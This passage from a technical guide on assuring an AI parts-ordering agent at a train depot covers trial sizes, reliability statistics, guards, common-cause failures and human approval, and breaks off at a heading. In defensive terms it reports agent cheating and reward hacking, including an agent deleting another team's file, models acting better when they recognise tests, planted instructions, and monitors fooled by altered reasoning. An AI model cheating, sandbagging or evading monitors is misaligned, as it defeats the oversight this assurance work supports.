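If a quarter of searches return such low stock, staff would have to look at the shelf 15 times a day. The result of about 1.1 depends on the 80% figure, which the depot could check from its daily counts.

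### A contract for the supplier's service

The supplier's contract starts with the depot's own obligations, such as the pack-size condition ORD-07. The depot then lists what it relies on:

| What the depot assumes | Check | Action if the check fails | What remains without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy:** the catalogue number identifies a part that fits the train | Software looks for it in the depot's approved-parts list | Software blocks the order and a buyer takes over | Errors in the approved list |
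| **Completeness:** an empty result means that the supplier does not sell the part | Software also searches for a part that the supplier always sells | The agent reports a fault and a buyer phones the supplier | A fault that hides only one part |
| **Timeliness:** parts arrive on the promised date | Software compares promised and actual dates every week | Buyers place urgent orders elsewhere | Delays that began since the last comparison |
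| **Confirmation:** the supplier has recorded each order exactly once | Software looks up every order by a unique reference | A buyer phones before anyone sends the order again | Orders that the supplier records but never dispatches |

The first check is useful only if the approved list comes from a source other than the supplier's catalogue. If the depot copied the list from the catalogue, both will contain the same errors and the check won't catch them. The train manufacturer's parts list would be a better source.

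The last term matters most when the service doesn't reply, because the agent can't tell whether the supplier received the order. If the agent sends it again, the depot may get two deliveries, and if it doesn't, the part may never come. Looking up the order by its reference solves this only if the supplier guarantees that new orders show up in the lookup immediately. The depot could instead ask the supplier to reject any second order with the same reference, so that the agent could safely send the order again.

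If the supplier offers neither guarantee, the depot depends on its buyers, and their capacity is another assumption to check. Suppose an outage leaves 30 orders unconfirmed at once, and buyers learn of it two hours after the fault reports, with two hours left before the delays count as harmful omissions. At ten minutes a call, one buyer can resolve 12 orders in that time, so the depot would need three buyers on duty.

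## Test the agent and work out what the results show

Contracts for the stock database and the supplier's service do not show that the agent uses their answers well. The depot can't inspect the hosted model, so most of its evidence on that point has to come from trials. The depot then has to argue that an agent that did well in trials will also do well at work.

### Eight assumptions behind established tests

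For their August 2026 review of testing in military command and control, Richard and colleagues collected 240 practices from 26 documents, mostly by defence organisations in the US, the UK and NATO. They asked what each practice takes for granted about the system under test, and arrived at eight assumptions in four groups:

| Group | Assumption | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | The agent builds new sequences of actions |
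| | Testers know the inputs when they design the test | The agent chooses what to read |
| | The connected tools and services are fixed before deployment | New tools and agents can join later |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | An early variation changes every later step |
| | Evidence holds until someone declares a change | Memory changes behaviour without any declared change |
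| | The objective stays the same | The agent reorders its priorities as it works |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents interpret each other's messages in ways nobody specified |
| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has time to step in | Speed, opacity and delegation leave less time and understanding |

In one of the review's scenarios, a system that allocates military units proposes two moves. One transfers a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit that screens the main force, an hour before that force goes into action. A tester who sorts actions into classes by type would put both under "reassign a unit" and might try only the harmless one. The depot could make the same mistake with the class "order one part for under £2,000", which includes both a spare reading lamp and the bearing that a train needs tonight.

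Another scenario shows why a changing objective is hard to test. A planning system moves a task down its list, either because new intelligence has arrived or because it has misread the commander's intent. The output is the same either way, so a tester who sees nothing else can't tell good judgement from a mistake. If the depot's agent postpones an order, the trial record has to show which information it relied on.

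Composability fails in a scenario where separate agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan is sound on its own, but the plans assume different troop positions and timings, so the fault appears only when someone combines them. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43% of the time by using two models together, but less than 3% of the time with either model alone.

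The review concludes that the documented methods cannot support broad claims about a whole system. It proposes ten narrower claims that a case could support as the methods mature:

- **On specifiability:** the agent has a limited role and context; evaluators can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks acceptable; and software checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before they take effect.
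- **On stability:** testers can separate a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation; they can trace its cause and judge whether it was justified; and corrections reach everything the agent has stored in time.
- **On composability:** testers establish confidence again for the assembled system; they can observe what passes between agents; they can trace failures to their origin; and they can detect new capabilities or goals that appear only in the assembly.

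The review proposes no claims about supervisability as a whole, because that would require studies of human operators. It also relies on the public record, so it may miss better methods in classified programmes. Richard and colleagues inferred the difficulties from the properties of agents and the descriptions of the tests, supplemented by a dozen interviews with experts they knew. They ran no experiments, so the table above is a good list of questions to ask about a trial but doesn't show how large each problem is in practice.

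### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the agent places a harmful order in a fraction *p* of tasks. If the trials are independent, it will complete *n* of them without a harmful order with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The depot wants an agent this bad to pass no more than 5% of the time, so it needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Engineers describe a clean result of this length as 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*. For the depot's targets, the formula gives:

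| What the depot wants to show | Clean trials needed | Time at 200 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 harmful omission in 5,000 tasks | 14,978 | 75 days |
| At most 1 harmful order in 10,000 tasks | 29,956 | 150 days |
| A 95% chance of no harmful order in the whole mission | About 1.05 million | 14 years |

The last row needs a much lower rate because the mission has 18,000 tasks. Solving (1 − p)^18,000 = 0.95 gives a rate of about 1 in 351,000.

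The time in the second row is already longer than the 90-day mission. Even if the agent completed the mission without a harmful order, the depot could claim only that the rate of harmful orders is below about 1 in 6,000.

The trial may also reject a good agent. An agent ten times better than the target, with 1 harmful order in 100,000 tasks, still has a 26% chance of at least one harmful order in 29,956 tasks. The depot could reduce this risk by running a longer trial of about 47,400 tasks and accepting at most one harmful order. It should choose the rule before the trial starts, because extending the trial after each failure gives a bad agent more chances to pass.

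Trials can run faster than real work, which helps most when a system receives inputs rarely. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing a system would need if each test lasted a tenth of a second and the required failure probability was one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing, while one that receives one input a month would need 16 days. They considered the 16-day figure optimistic, because slow systems usually take longer over each input.

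If a simulated task takes two minutes and 20 copies run at once, the depot could complete 29,956 trials in about 50 hours. Checking the answers at two minutes each would take a buyer about 1,000 hours and cost £30,000 at £30 an hour. Checking 1.05 million trials would cost about £1 million. The depot would also have to find 14 years' worth of fault reports for that many trials, because its agent receives a task about every seven minutes.

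### What the calculation takes for granted

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) examined 456 recorded runs of a customer-service agent, four attempts at each of 114 tasks. There was one rule that the agent never broke. If all 456 runs were independent, this would show with 95% confidence that the agent breaks that rule in less than 0.66% of runs. But attempts at the same task resemble each other, and treating the 114 tasks as the independent units raises the limit to 2.6%. Similarly, if the depot reached 30,000 trials by running 3,000 fault reports ten times each, it could safely claim only a rate below about 1 in 1,000. The repeats are still useful for measuring how much the agent varies on the same task.

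The trial tasks must also represent the real ones. Suppose a tenth of the depot's work involves winter faults, all the trials use summer records, and the agent places a harmful order in 1 of every 500 winter tasks. Winter faults alone then lead to 1 harmful order in every 5,000 tasks overall, twice the limit, and no number of summer trials would reveal it. Representative trials are harder to design for an agent because it chooses what to look up. If the simulated supplier always replies, the trials may never include the searches the agent makes when the real one is down.

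The depot faces a dilemma in keeping the system unchanged. If it clears the agent's memory before each trial, it never tests an agent that has accumulated 60 days of notes. If it leaves the memory in place, one bad note can affect hundreds of later trials, so those trials are no longer independent.

The depot could avoid this problem by simulating whole missions, each starting with an empty memory and running through 18,000 tasks. By the same formula, if 59 simulated missions all finished without a harmful order, the depot could be 95% confident that at least 95% of missions would do so. That is about 1.06 million tasks, almost the same number as before, but tasks within a mission would no longer have to be independent. The missions would still have to be independent of each other, so each would need its own fault reports.

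Finally, someone has to notice each failure. If the depot's checks catch only 80% of harmful orders, it needs about 37,400 clean trials instead of 29,956. The depot can't rely on the agent to report its own mistakes. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models about their cheating in its tests, they acknowledged that it was wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

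A second model could score the trials more cheaply than a buyer, but the depot would first have to test the scorer. Richard and colleagues consider such scorers better for finding cases worth a closer look than for certification. They cite a study in which researchers altered an agent's written reasoning but not its actions, which raised the scoring model's false positive rate by up to 90%.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

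Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean trial implies about the future. They modelled an observer who begins with no useful belief about the failure rate. After a time *t₀* without failure, the probability of a further time *t* without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Counting tasks instead of hours, the depot's 29,956 clean trials would give a

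29,956 / (29,956 + 18,000) ≈ 62%

chance of a mission without a harmful order. For the first ten days alone the figure is about 94%, which is a reason to begin with a short deployment.

In practice, testing therefore cannot show that a system meets aircraft-level targets or rail's strictest hazard rates, even if many copies are tested. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system fails once in ten billion hours on average, testers running 10,000 copies continuously would wait about 114 years for the first failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at the most demanding integrity level, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

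Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the limit. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so fixing each remaining fault improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

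A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except a long period of running without failures afterwards. This is a serious problem for agents, because a sentence the depot adds to the agent's instructions after a wrong order could affect any later task. The depot should count only the trials it ran after the last change, unless it can argue that the change could not have affected the results of earlier trials.

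The depot's own target is still reachable despite these results. At 200 tasks a day, one harmful order in 10,000 tasks is roughly one every 1,200 hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability. But if the depot allowed no more than 1 dangerous brake order in 100 million tasks, it would need about 300 million trials without one, or some 4,100 years of work at that rate.

### What earlier evidence can add

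Trials can support a stronger claim about a component that the depot already has good reason to trust. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a full prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing begins, and few assessors could justify one in detail. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior that fits them, and reports the worst result.

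In a simple version, the assessor has confidence *θ* that the component has no relevant fault at all. If it does have one, nobody knows its failure rate *p*. After *n* clean trials, the probability that the next *m* tasks are also clean is

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

and the assessor uses whichever value of *p* makes this lowest. With 30,000 clean trials and a mission of 18,000 tasks, the results are:

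| Confidence beforehand that there is no fault | Guaranteed probability of a clean mission |
|---|---|
| 90% | 98% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 1% | 30% |
| 0% | None |

Some of the depot's software could qualify for the upper rows. For example, an engineer can read all of a small program that compares each part number with an approved list, and may reasonably be 90% confident that it is correct. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb for software with strong conventional assurance is that, if an assessor is 95% confident it has no faults, *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* likely. They also suggest that the initial claim cover only the first year of service, and that the record from that year be used to support the next claim.

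The agent belongs near the bottom of the table. Nobody could credibly argue that a language model will never misread a fault report, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the method may not apply to AI components because conventional assurance does not suit them. An assessor might instead have grounds to believe that the agent's error rate is below some low figure, but would have to state those grounds.

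The builder's record is unlikely to be enough. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all *n* previous projects, and the observer has no other information, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A builder whose first four agents all succeeded would have a 5/6 probability of success with the fifth, even if all five projects were equally difficult. Combining this record with a long trial without failures gives stronger evidence than either alone, but they don't expect a dramatic improvement.

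An assessor who can't justify assuming that trials are independent could use a model with weaker assumptions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies conservative inference to tests that may influence each other, and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) does without the independence assumption.

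### Why two kinds of evidence may fail together

Multiplying the error rates of two checks can underestimate how often both fail, even if separate teams built the checks and shared nothing. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one check suggests that the input was hard and that the other check is more likely to fail too.

Suppose a buyer and a second model both look for wrong orders in the trial results. For the 90% of orders that come from clear fault reports, each misses 1 error in 100. For the 10% that come from vague reports, each misses 40 in 100. If errors are equally common in both groups, each check misses 4.9% of them overall. Multiplying the two rates suggests that both miss the same error only 0.24% of the time. The true figure is

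0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.4² ≈ 1.6%

which is nearly seven times higher.

Experiments have found the same effect in software. Butler and Finelli describe one in which Knight and Leveson collected 27 versions of a program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. A test that finds no joint failures is not much reassurance. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours on average, testers could run them for 100 years and probably not see it happen.

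Shared information can create the same problem. Huang trained a monitor on the benchmark's scores to predict failure from the first steps of a customer-service run. The monitor and the benchmark's own scoring both flagged 161 runs, when about 93 would be expected if the two were independent. The monitor had mostly learned to repeat the scores, so this agreement adds little evidence that the flagged runs really failed. It caught none of the 30 cases of a kind of rule-breaking that the scores ignored.

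### Record what each method can settle

Huang's main proposal is a ledger that lists each requirement beside the evidence for it. The customer-service runs, which come from a public telecom benchmark, show why one is useful. Huang added the checking methods one at a time:

| Method | What it examines | Runs flagged so far, of 456 | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | Whether the task ended as required | 231 | How the agent got there |
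| Rule checker | The full log, against 20 written rules | 391 | Requirements that nobody wrote down |
| Support check | Whether the agent's own information justified its action | 401 | Whether a justified action was correct |
| Early-warning monitor | The first steps of the run | 407 | Failures missing from its training labels |
| Gate | One proposed action, before it happens | 407 | Actions that the agent should take but doesn't |

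In one run, the agent read that a customer's contract had ended and restored the phone line anyway, which the rules forbid. It then transferred the customer to a person, as the benchmark required, and received full marks. In another run, the agent read twice that the customer had plenty of data left, told the customer so, and then sold them more data. The rule checker reported no violation because the agent had checked the usage and the price first.

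For each requirement, the ledger records whether the evidence establishes it, a method addresses it without establishing it, or no method addresses it. Each entry also names the system it applies to. The agent Huang observed broke the rule about ended contracts in 30 of the 32 runs where the rule applied, so that agent does not meet the requirement. A gate would have blocked all 30 attempts, which establishes the requirement for a system with the gate. Huang keeps these as separate entries because nobody has run the gated system to see what else it would do.

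The 49 runs that no method flagged are not proof of good behaviour, since each method looks only for its own kind of failure. Nor does a low rate of bad outcomes limit the rate of broken rules. The depot would have to add the cases that its outcome check passes:

P(rule broken) ≤ P(bad outcome) + P(rule broken, but outcome passes)

An agent could, for example, deliver every part on time and regularly exceed the £2,000 limit. Measuring outcomes more precisely would never reveal this.

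The counts are weak evidence about current agents because the model dates from early 2025, all the runs come from one benchmark, and Huang used simple substitutes for some of the methods. The ledger does not depend on those counts, and the depot could keep one in a spreadsheet.

### Judge results from suppliers and outside testers

InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) notes that most public safety data about AI models comes from their developers. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has sections on biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities, which are very different from those an agent needs to order train parts.

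In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published results that come closer. Its tests measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a forbidden boundary. In one case an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

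The models differed widely in how often they cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

This is useful evidence for choosing a model because Gray Swan isn't one of the developers, tested 20 models on the same benchmark, and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. A depot considering Gemini 3.8 Flash would need a very good reason to use it.

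The figures are much weaker evidence for the depot's claim. They measure cheating, while the depot's limit is on harmful orders. Even 0.8% is 80 times that limit, but the rates aren't directly comparable because many wrong orders involve no cheating and some cheating would do the depot no harm. Twenty-five scenarios are also a small sample of the situations an agent may meet. A model that never cheated in 25 independently chosen scenarios might still cheat in up to 11% of similar ones, at 95% confidence.

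Other testers' figures are hard to compare with these. AISI found that all five models in its cybersecurity tests attempted to cheat. *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report (茄子, 2026), gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. AISI tested older models on different tasks and used its own definition of cheating, so rates of 7.8% there and 8.0% at Gray Swan do not show that two models are equally honest. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its rates as lower limits because its automated monitor may miss cases. NIST, the US standards institute, likewise presents its counts of cheating as detections by its current tool, not as absolute claims about any model.

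To use any of these rates, the depot needs a warrant that connects them to its own work. One possible warrant is the title claim of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA gives it some support, describing research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. A high cheating rate on minor tasks is a reason to worry about important ones, but a low rate doesn't show that the model will behave when more is at stake.

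### What carries over to another setting

Huang treats an agent as a combination of model, instructions, policies, tools, permissions and environment. Changing any of these creates a new system, and old evidence applies only if somebody can argue that the change doesn't matter. The depot could probably make that argument if the supplier redesigned its invoices, which the agent never reads. That argument would be much harder to make if the builder replaced the agent's scaffold. In research on multi-agent systems cited by Richard and colleagues, the choice of framework affected performance about as much as the choice of model.

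A new task or site causes a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly between sites, and that nobody could predict reliability in one environment from tests in another. A second depot that used the same agent but had different mechanics would therefore need its own trials.

Failures in one depot's trial are a better guide for a second depot than successes are. If the agent once confused two similar part numbers, the second depot should test for that mistake, whatever model it uses. It can't assume the agent won't make the mistake there just because it never did in the first trial. The second depot can often reuse the trial tasks and scoring method, which saves much of the work of a new trial.

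A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose the depot's agent recognises 90% of its trials as artificial and takes special care over those. Only about 3,000 of 29,956 clean trials would then be evidence of its normal behaviour, and the depot could claim a failure rate of only about 1 in 1,000. The depot wouldn't know which 3,000 they were, and if the agent recognised every trial, the results would provide no evidence about its ordinary work. This matters most for cheating and deliberate sabotage. Trials can still reveal mistakes such as confusing two parts, because extra care may not help a model that can't tell them apart.

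The depot can make its trials harder to recognise by giving the agent live fault reports while buyers keep placing the real orders. Software would intercept the agent's orders, and the depot would compare them with the buyers'. The agent might still notice that its orders never arrive.

Once the agent is at work, the depot can check whether the trials accurately predicted how often it makes mistakes. If the agent made 40 wrong orders of any severity in 20,000 trial tasks, the depot should expect about 10 in the first 5,000 real ones. If buyers found 25, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The agent might have recognised that it was being tested, or the trial tasks might have been too easy. In either case, the depot could no longer use the trial results to support its claim.

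## Limit what an unassured model can do

Even after a long trial, the depot's argument is weak if the agent recognised that it was being tested or if the winter brings faults that did not occur in the trial. The depot can rely less on trials if it limits the damage the agent can do when it is wrong.

This is the main idea of what Bloomfield and Rushby call the dependability perspective. Since nobody fully understands a large AI model, they base the most important claims on simpler parts around it that engineers can examine in full. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they later called this "safe use of AI", as opposed to "safe AI", which means making the model itself trustworthy.

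Winther and Fredriksen (2025) draw this contrast in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, using a car as the example. AI that analyses camera images can run the adaptive cruise control without being critical to safety, as long as a separate function with radar and simple rules prevents collisions. If the AI errs, the separate function has to step in more often. That is a reliability problem, which usually needs much less rigorous assurance than a safety problem. Turning a safety problem into a reliability problem helps the depot less, because a safeguard that stops an order may hold up a part that a train needs tonight.

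Bloomfield and Rushby urge engineers to stop trying to align models, but their argument doesn't require this. A better model puts fewer demands on the safeguards around it, and they themselves call improvements to models "welcome and necessary", though insufficient.

Engineers have used the underlying design for decades under the name Simplex. As *GURU* (2026) describes it, an unverified component does the work while a decision module monitors the system and hands control to a verified fallback if the system nears the edge of its safe range. *ADMITBench* (2026) mentions a "Black-Box" version for components whose internals are unavailable, as the model's are to the depot. In the terms of *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the design separates capability from authority. The depot's model may propose any order, but other software decides which orders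 reach the supplier.

### Narrow permissions

The simplest limit to argue about is one that denies the agent a power, because the argument doesn't require knowing how often the model fails. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) gives the example of a diagnosis agent that can't call arbitrary tools and carries out only pre-approved actions, so that an error in its reasoning doesn't become a safety incident.

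To rely on this limit, the depot must show that the purchasing software enforces it, since an instruction to the agent is not enough. A tester can log in with the agent's credentials and try to place each kind of forbidden order. The tester should also look for indirect routes, such as ordering an overhaul kit that contains a brake pad the agent can't order directly, or sending a request to another program with wider permissions.

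### Reversible actions

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between harms that people can recover from at a tolerable loss and harms that nobody can undo, such as the loss of secret information. If the supplier accepts cancellations for an hour, a wrong order is recoverable for that hour.

The depot can count this only if somebody finds the error in time and the cancellation works. A buyer who reviews all the day's orders at five o'clock will be too late for most of them. A buyer who reviews new orders every 30 minutes will see each one with at least half an hour left to cancel it. The depot would also have to measure what share of wrong orders these reviews catch, and cancel some real orders to check that the supplier doesn't dispatch them anyway.

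Winther and Fredriksen point out that a monitor can check either the AI's output or the state of the system that the AI affects. Checking the state gives the AI more freedom, but it works only if the state changes slowly enough for someone to intervene. The depot can slow the change by holding non-urgent orders in its own software for an hour, which uses a quarter of the four hours it has before a missing order counts as a harmful omission.

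### Limits on rate and value

Some limits can be enforced without judging individual orders. Bloomfield and Rushby describe "viability domains", regions of operation in which a system stays safe. Operators can protect a nuclear reactor by measuring a few flows, temperatures and pressures, without modelling every detail of the core. The depot might similarly measure daily spending and the number of orders for each part.

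Take the earlier example in which a wrong entry in the parts list leads to ten harmful orders, and the depot expects 0.18 such batches per mission. Suppose software refuses a fourth order for the same part in a day, and a buyer then finds and corrects the entry. The expected number of harmful orders falls from 1.8 to

0.18 × 3 = 0.54

The chance of a mission without any harmful order is still about 84%, because the limit doesn't prevent the first mistake.

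The depot must show that the counter runs outside the agent, survives a restart and covers every copy of the agent. If two copies each keep their own total, together they can spend twice the limit. The depot also needs evidence that ordinary demand rarely reaches the limit. In a cold week, mechanics may need six identical heaters in one morning, and a limit of three would delay the other three.

### Give the guard its own picture of the world

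A guard checks each proposed action and can block it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a guard when checking a result is easier than producing it. The guard can be a short program that engineers verify thoroughly, but that isn't enough.

A guard compares the proposed action with some picture of the world. If the AI built that picture and got it wrong, the guard will approve a wrong action even though its own code is correct. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains this problem for self-driving cars. Suppose a mechanic reports a fault on train 214, and the agent misreads the number as 241 and proposes ordering a door motor that fits train 241. The guard will let the order through if it takes the train number from the agent's proposal, but will block it if it takes the number from the mechanic's original form.

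Automatic emergency braking avoids the problem by using a simple sensor, such as radar, and a simple account of how vehicles move. Engineers can give strong assurance for it in a narrow setting, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. But it may brake hard when there is no danger and cause a rear-end collision.

Bloomfield and Rushby's remedy is another layer between the main system and the emergency brake. The main system might classify an object as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The middle layer, with its own AI, treats the object as a possible hazard and changes lanes early, so that the emergency brake never has to act. The middle layer doesn't need strong assurance because it only has to reduce the demands on the brake. At the depot, a second model could refer doubtful orders to the mechanic before they reach the guard.

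Winther and Fredriksen list three claims that a case must support when a monitor and an existing control system together keep an AI safe:

- The monitor detects that the system has left its bounds and hands over control before the system becomes unsafe.
- The existing control system can avoid an unsafe state once it has control.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the existing control system fail.

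The depot's case also has to show that no order can bypass the guard. If the guard crashes, orders should wait. The agent must not be able to edit the approved-parts list that the guard uses.

### What a guard saves in testing

The probability that a task ends in a harmful order is

P(agent proposes a harmful order) × P(guard misses it, given that the agent proposed it)

The depot's limit is 1 in 10,000, so a better guard allows a less reliable model. With the formula for failure-free trials, at 95% confidence, the requirements are:

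| Harmful orders the guard misses | Harmful proposals the agent may make | Clean trial tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| All (no guard) | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 29,956 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 tasks | 2,995 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 tasks | 299 |

The guard's miss rate needs evidence too. To show that the guard misses no more than 1% of harmful orders, the depot must test it on 299 of them and see it catch them all. The test orders should resemble the harmful orders that the agent proposes. If testers write only orders with wrong part numbers, the test won't show whether the guard catches orders for the right part on the wrong date.

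The depot now relies on two results, each with 95% confidence. Each has up to a 5% chance of misleading the depot, so the chance that at least one does is at most 10%, even if the two errors are related. The joint confidence is therefore at least 90%. To reach 95% overall, the depot could require 97.5% from each, which takes 368 clean tasks and 368 caught orders, still far less work than 29,956 tasks.

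After its earlier trial, the depot had to assume a harmful rate of 1 in 500, so whether it meets the limit depends on the guard. A guard that misses 1% of harmful cases reduces the rate to 1 in 50,000, but one that misses 10% reduces it only to 1 in 5,000, which is twice the limit.

Guards also stop some good orders. At the depot's maximum of 200 orders a day, a guard that wrongly stops 2% of them sends about four a day to staff, or 360 over the mission. If 1 in 100 of those waits so long that it becomes a harmful omission, the depot should expect 3.6 omissions from this cause, which uses up its whole allowance.

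Rules not fitted to the task can be much worse. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study in which generic rules fired on 29.3% of harmless runs. At that rate, the depot's buyers would have to clear about 59 good orders a day, which would take nearly ten hours at ten minutes each. The depot should test the guard on both good and harmful orders and report both error rates.

### When the guard and the agent fail together

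A guard may miss 1% of harmful orders in tests and many more in service, because some causes affect the agent and the guard at once. Suppose 1 in 11 of the agent's harmful orders has a cause that also makes the guard fail, and the guard misses 1% of the others. Its overall miss rate is

1/11 + 10/11 × 1/100 = 10%

The agent then has to meet 1 in 1,000, and the depot needs 2,995 clean tasks, ten times as many as before.

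The shared cause could be any of these:

- **The model.** If a second copy of the same model checks the orders, it may misread the same fault report, or follow the same instruction that an attacker planted in a document.
- **The data.** If the agent and the guard both use a parts list with a wrong entry, the guard will confirm the agent's mistake.
- **The host.** One outage can stop both. This is dangerous if the purchasing software treats the lack of a reply from the guard as approval.

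Other industries have learned this from experience. According to *GURU*, the main common-cause concern in nuclear plants' digital control systems is a software fault shared by every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. *Mitigating potential deviations*, by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, cites the 2003 North American blackout, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones.

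Giving the guard a different design from the agent usually helps, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers can rarely show how much it helps in a particular system. The depot should therefore measure how often the guard misses the agent's actual mistakes, rather than multiply the agent's and guard's error rates from separate tests. Bloomfield and Rushby also say that relying on adjustments to the model for protection "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse", so the depot shouldn't count an instruction that tells the agent to check its own work as a guard.

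### How independent a checker is

A protocol for auditing AI agents offers a way to grade the separation between an agent and whoever checks it. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give each audit a grade from 0 to 3 on three scales:

| Grade | Who controls the checker | What the checker shares with the agent | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
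|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | Same model version, instructions, tools and host | The agent, since the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team under the same management | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or host | The operator, host or provider, since they control the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the operator pays | Different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud | The provider, but only before it commits the record to an outside witness |
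| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays it | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware that produced the record |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. If a supplier won't disclose what its checker is built on, the grade on the middle scale can't be higher than 1, because the checker can't be assumed to be independent.

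The protocol grades audits, but the depot can ask the same questions about a guard. If the depot's own staff ran a second agent on the same model, using the host's logs, it would get grades of 1, 0 and 1, and therefore 0 overall. The approved-parts program contains no AI, so its grade on the middle scale depends on where it gets its data. It would lose its advantage if it read the supplier's catalogue through the same connection as the agent. Ghanem and Al-Bander also mention that the people who wrote the checker and set up the agent may have misunderstood the requirement in the same way, a shared fault that no list of components reveals.

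Buying more AI checkers is a poor substitute for a different kind of check. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that carried about as much information as two independent ones. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two judges' errors, *n* judges are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Nine judges worth two implies a correlation of about 0.44, and at that level even an unlimited panel would be worth only about 2.3.

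Reliability engineers measure the same problem with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. IEC 61508 gives an expected range of about 0.005 to 0.05 for electronics of different designs, whereas the panel's result implies up to about 0.46. The comparison is rough because the judges scored text, and hard cases could produce the same correlation even if the judges shared no component.

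Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate what different audits would find, using assumed values for the main quantities. For the type of fault it handles worst, an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family would find and report 8.9% of the faults that the agent missed. An internal team with different technology and secure records would reach 51.6%. These percentages are not measurements, but they give the depot a reason to ask what an outside assessor's tools run on before hiring the assessor.

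### Human approval

A buyer who approves each order doesn't share a model or a host with the agent, but can rely on the same information and may find the same fault reports hard to interpret. People also tend to accept what a machine proposes (automation bias).

The depot can count human approval as a safeguard if buyers catch enough planted errors under normal working conditions. If they catch 29 out of 29, the depot can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 10% of such errors. To show with the same confidence that they miss fewer than 1%, they would have to catch 299 in a row, which few people could do. Human approval alone is therefore more likely to justify the middle row of the table above than the bottom one.

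How often the planted errors appear also matters. An agent that makes 1 wrong order in 500 tasks sends the buyers one about every two and a half days. If one in every ten orders in a test is wrong, the buyers will probably be more alert than usual. The depot could instead plant one wrong order a day for 29 days and use software to intercept any that the buyers approve.

Buyers also need the mechanic's original report, because the agent may repeat its own mistake in its summary. They need enough time too, since checking 200 orders a day at two minutes each takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. A depot that gives one buyer two hours for the job should test approval at 36 seconds an order.

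### A fallback that keeps the work going

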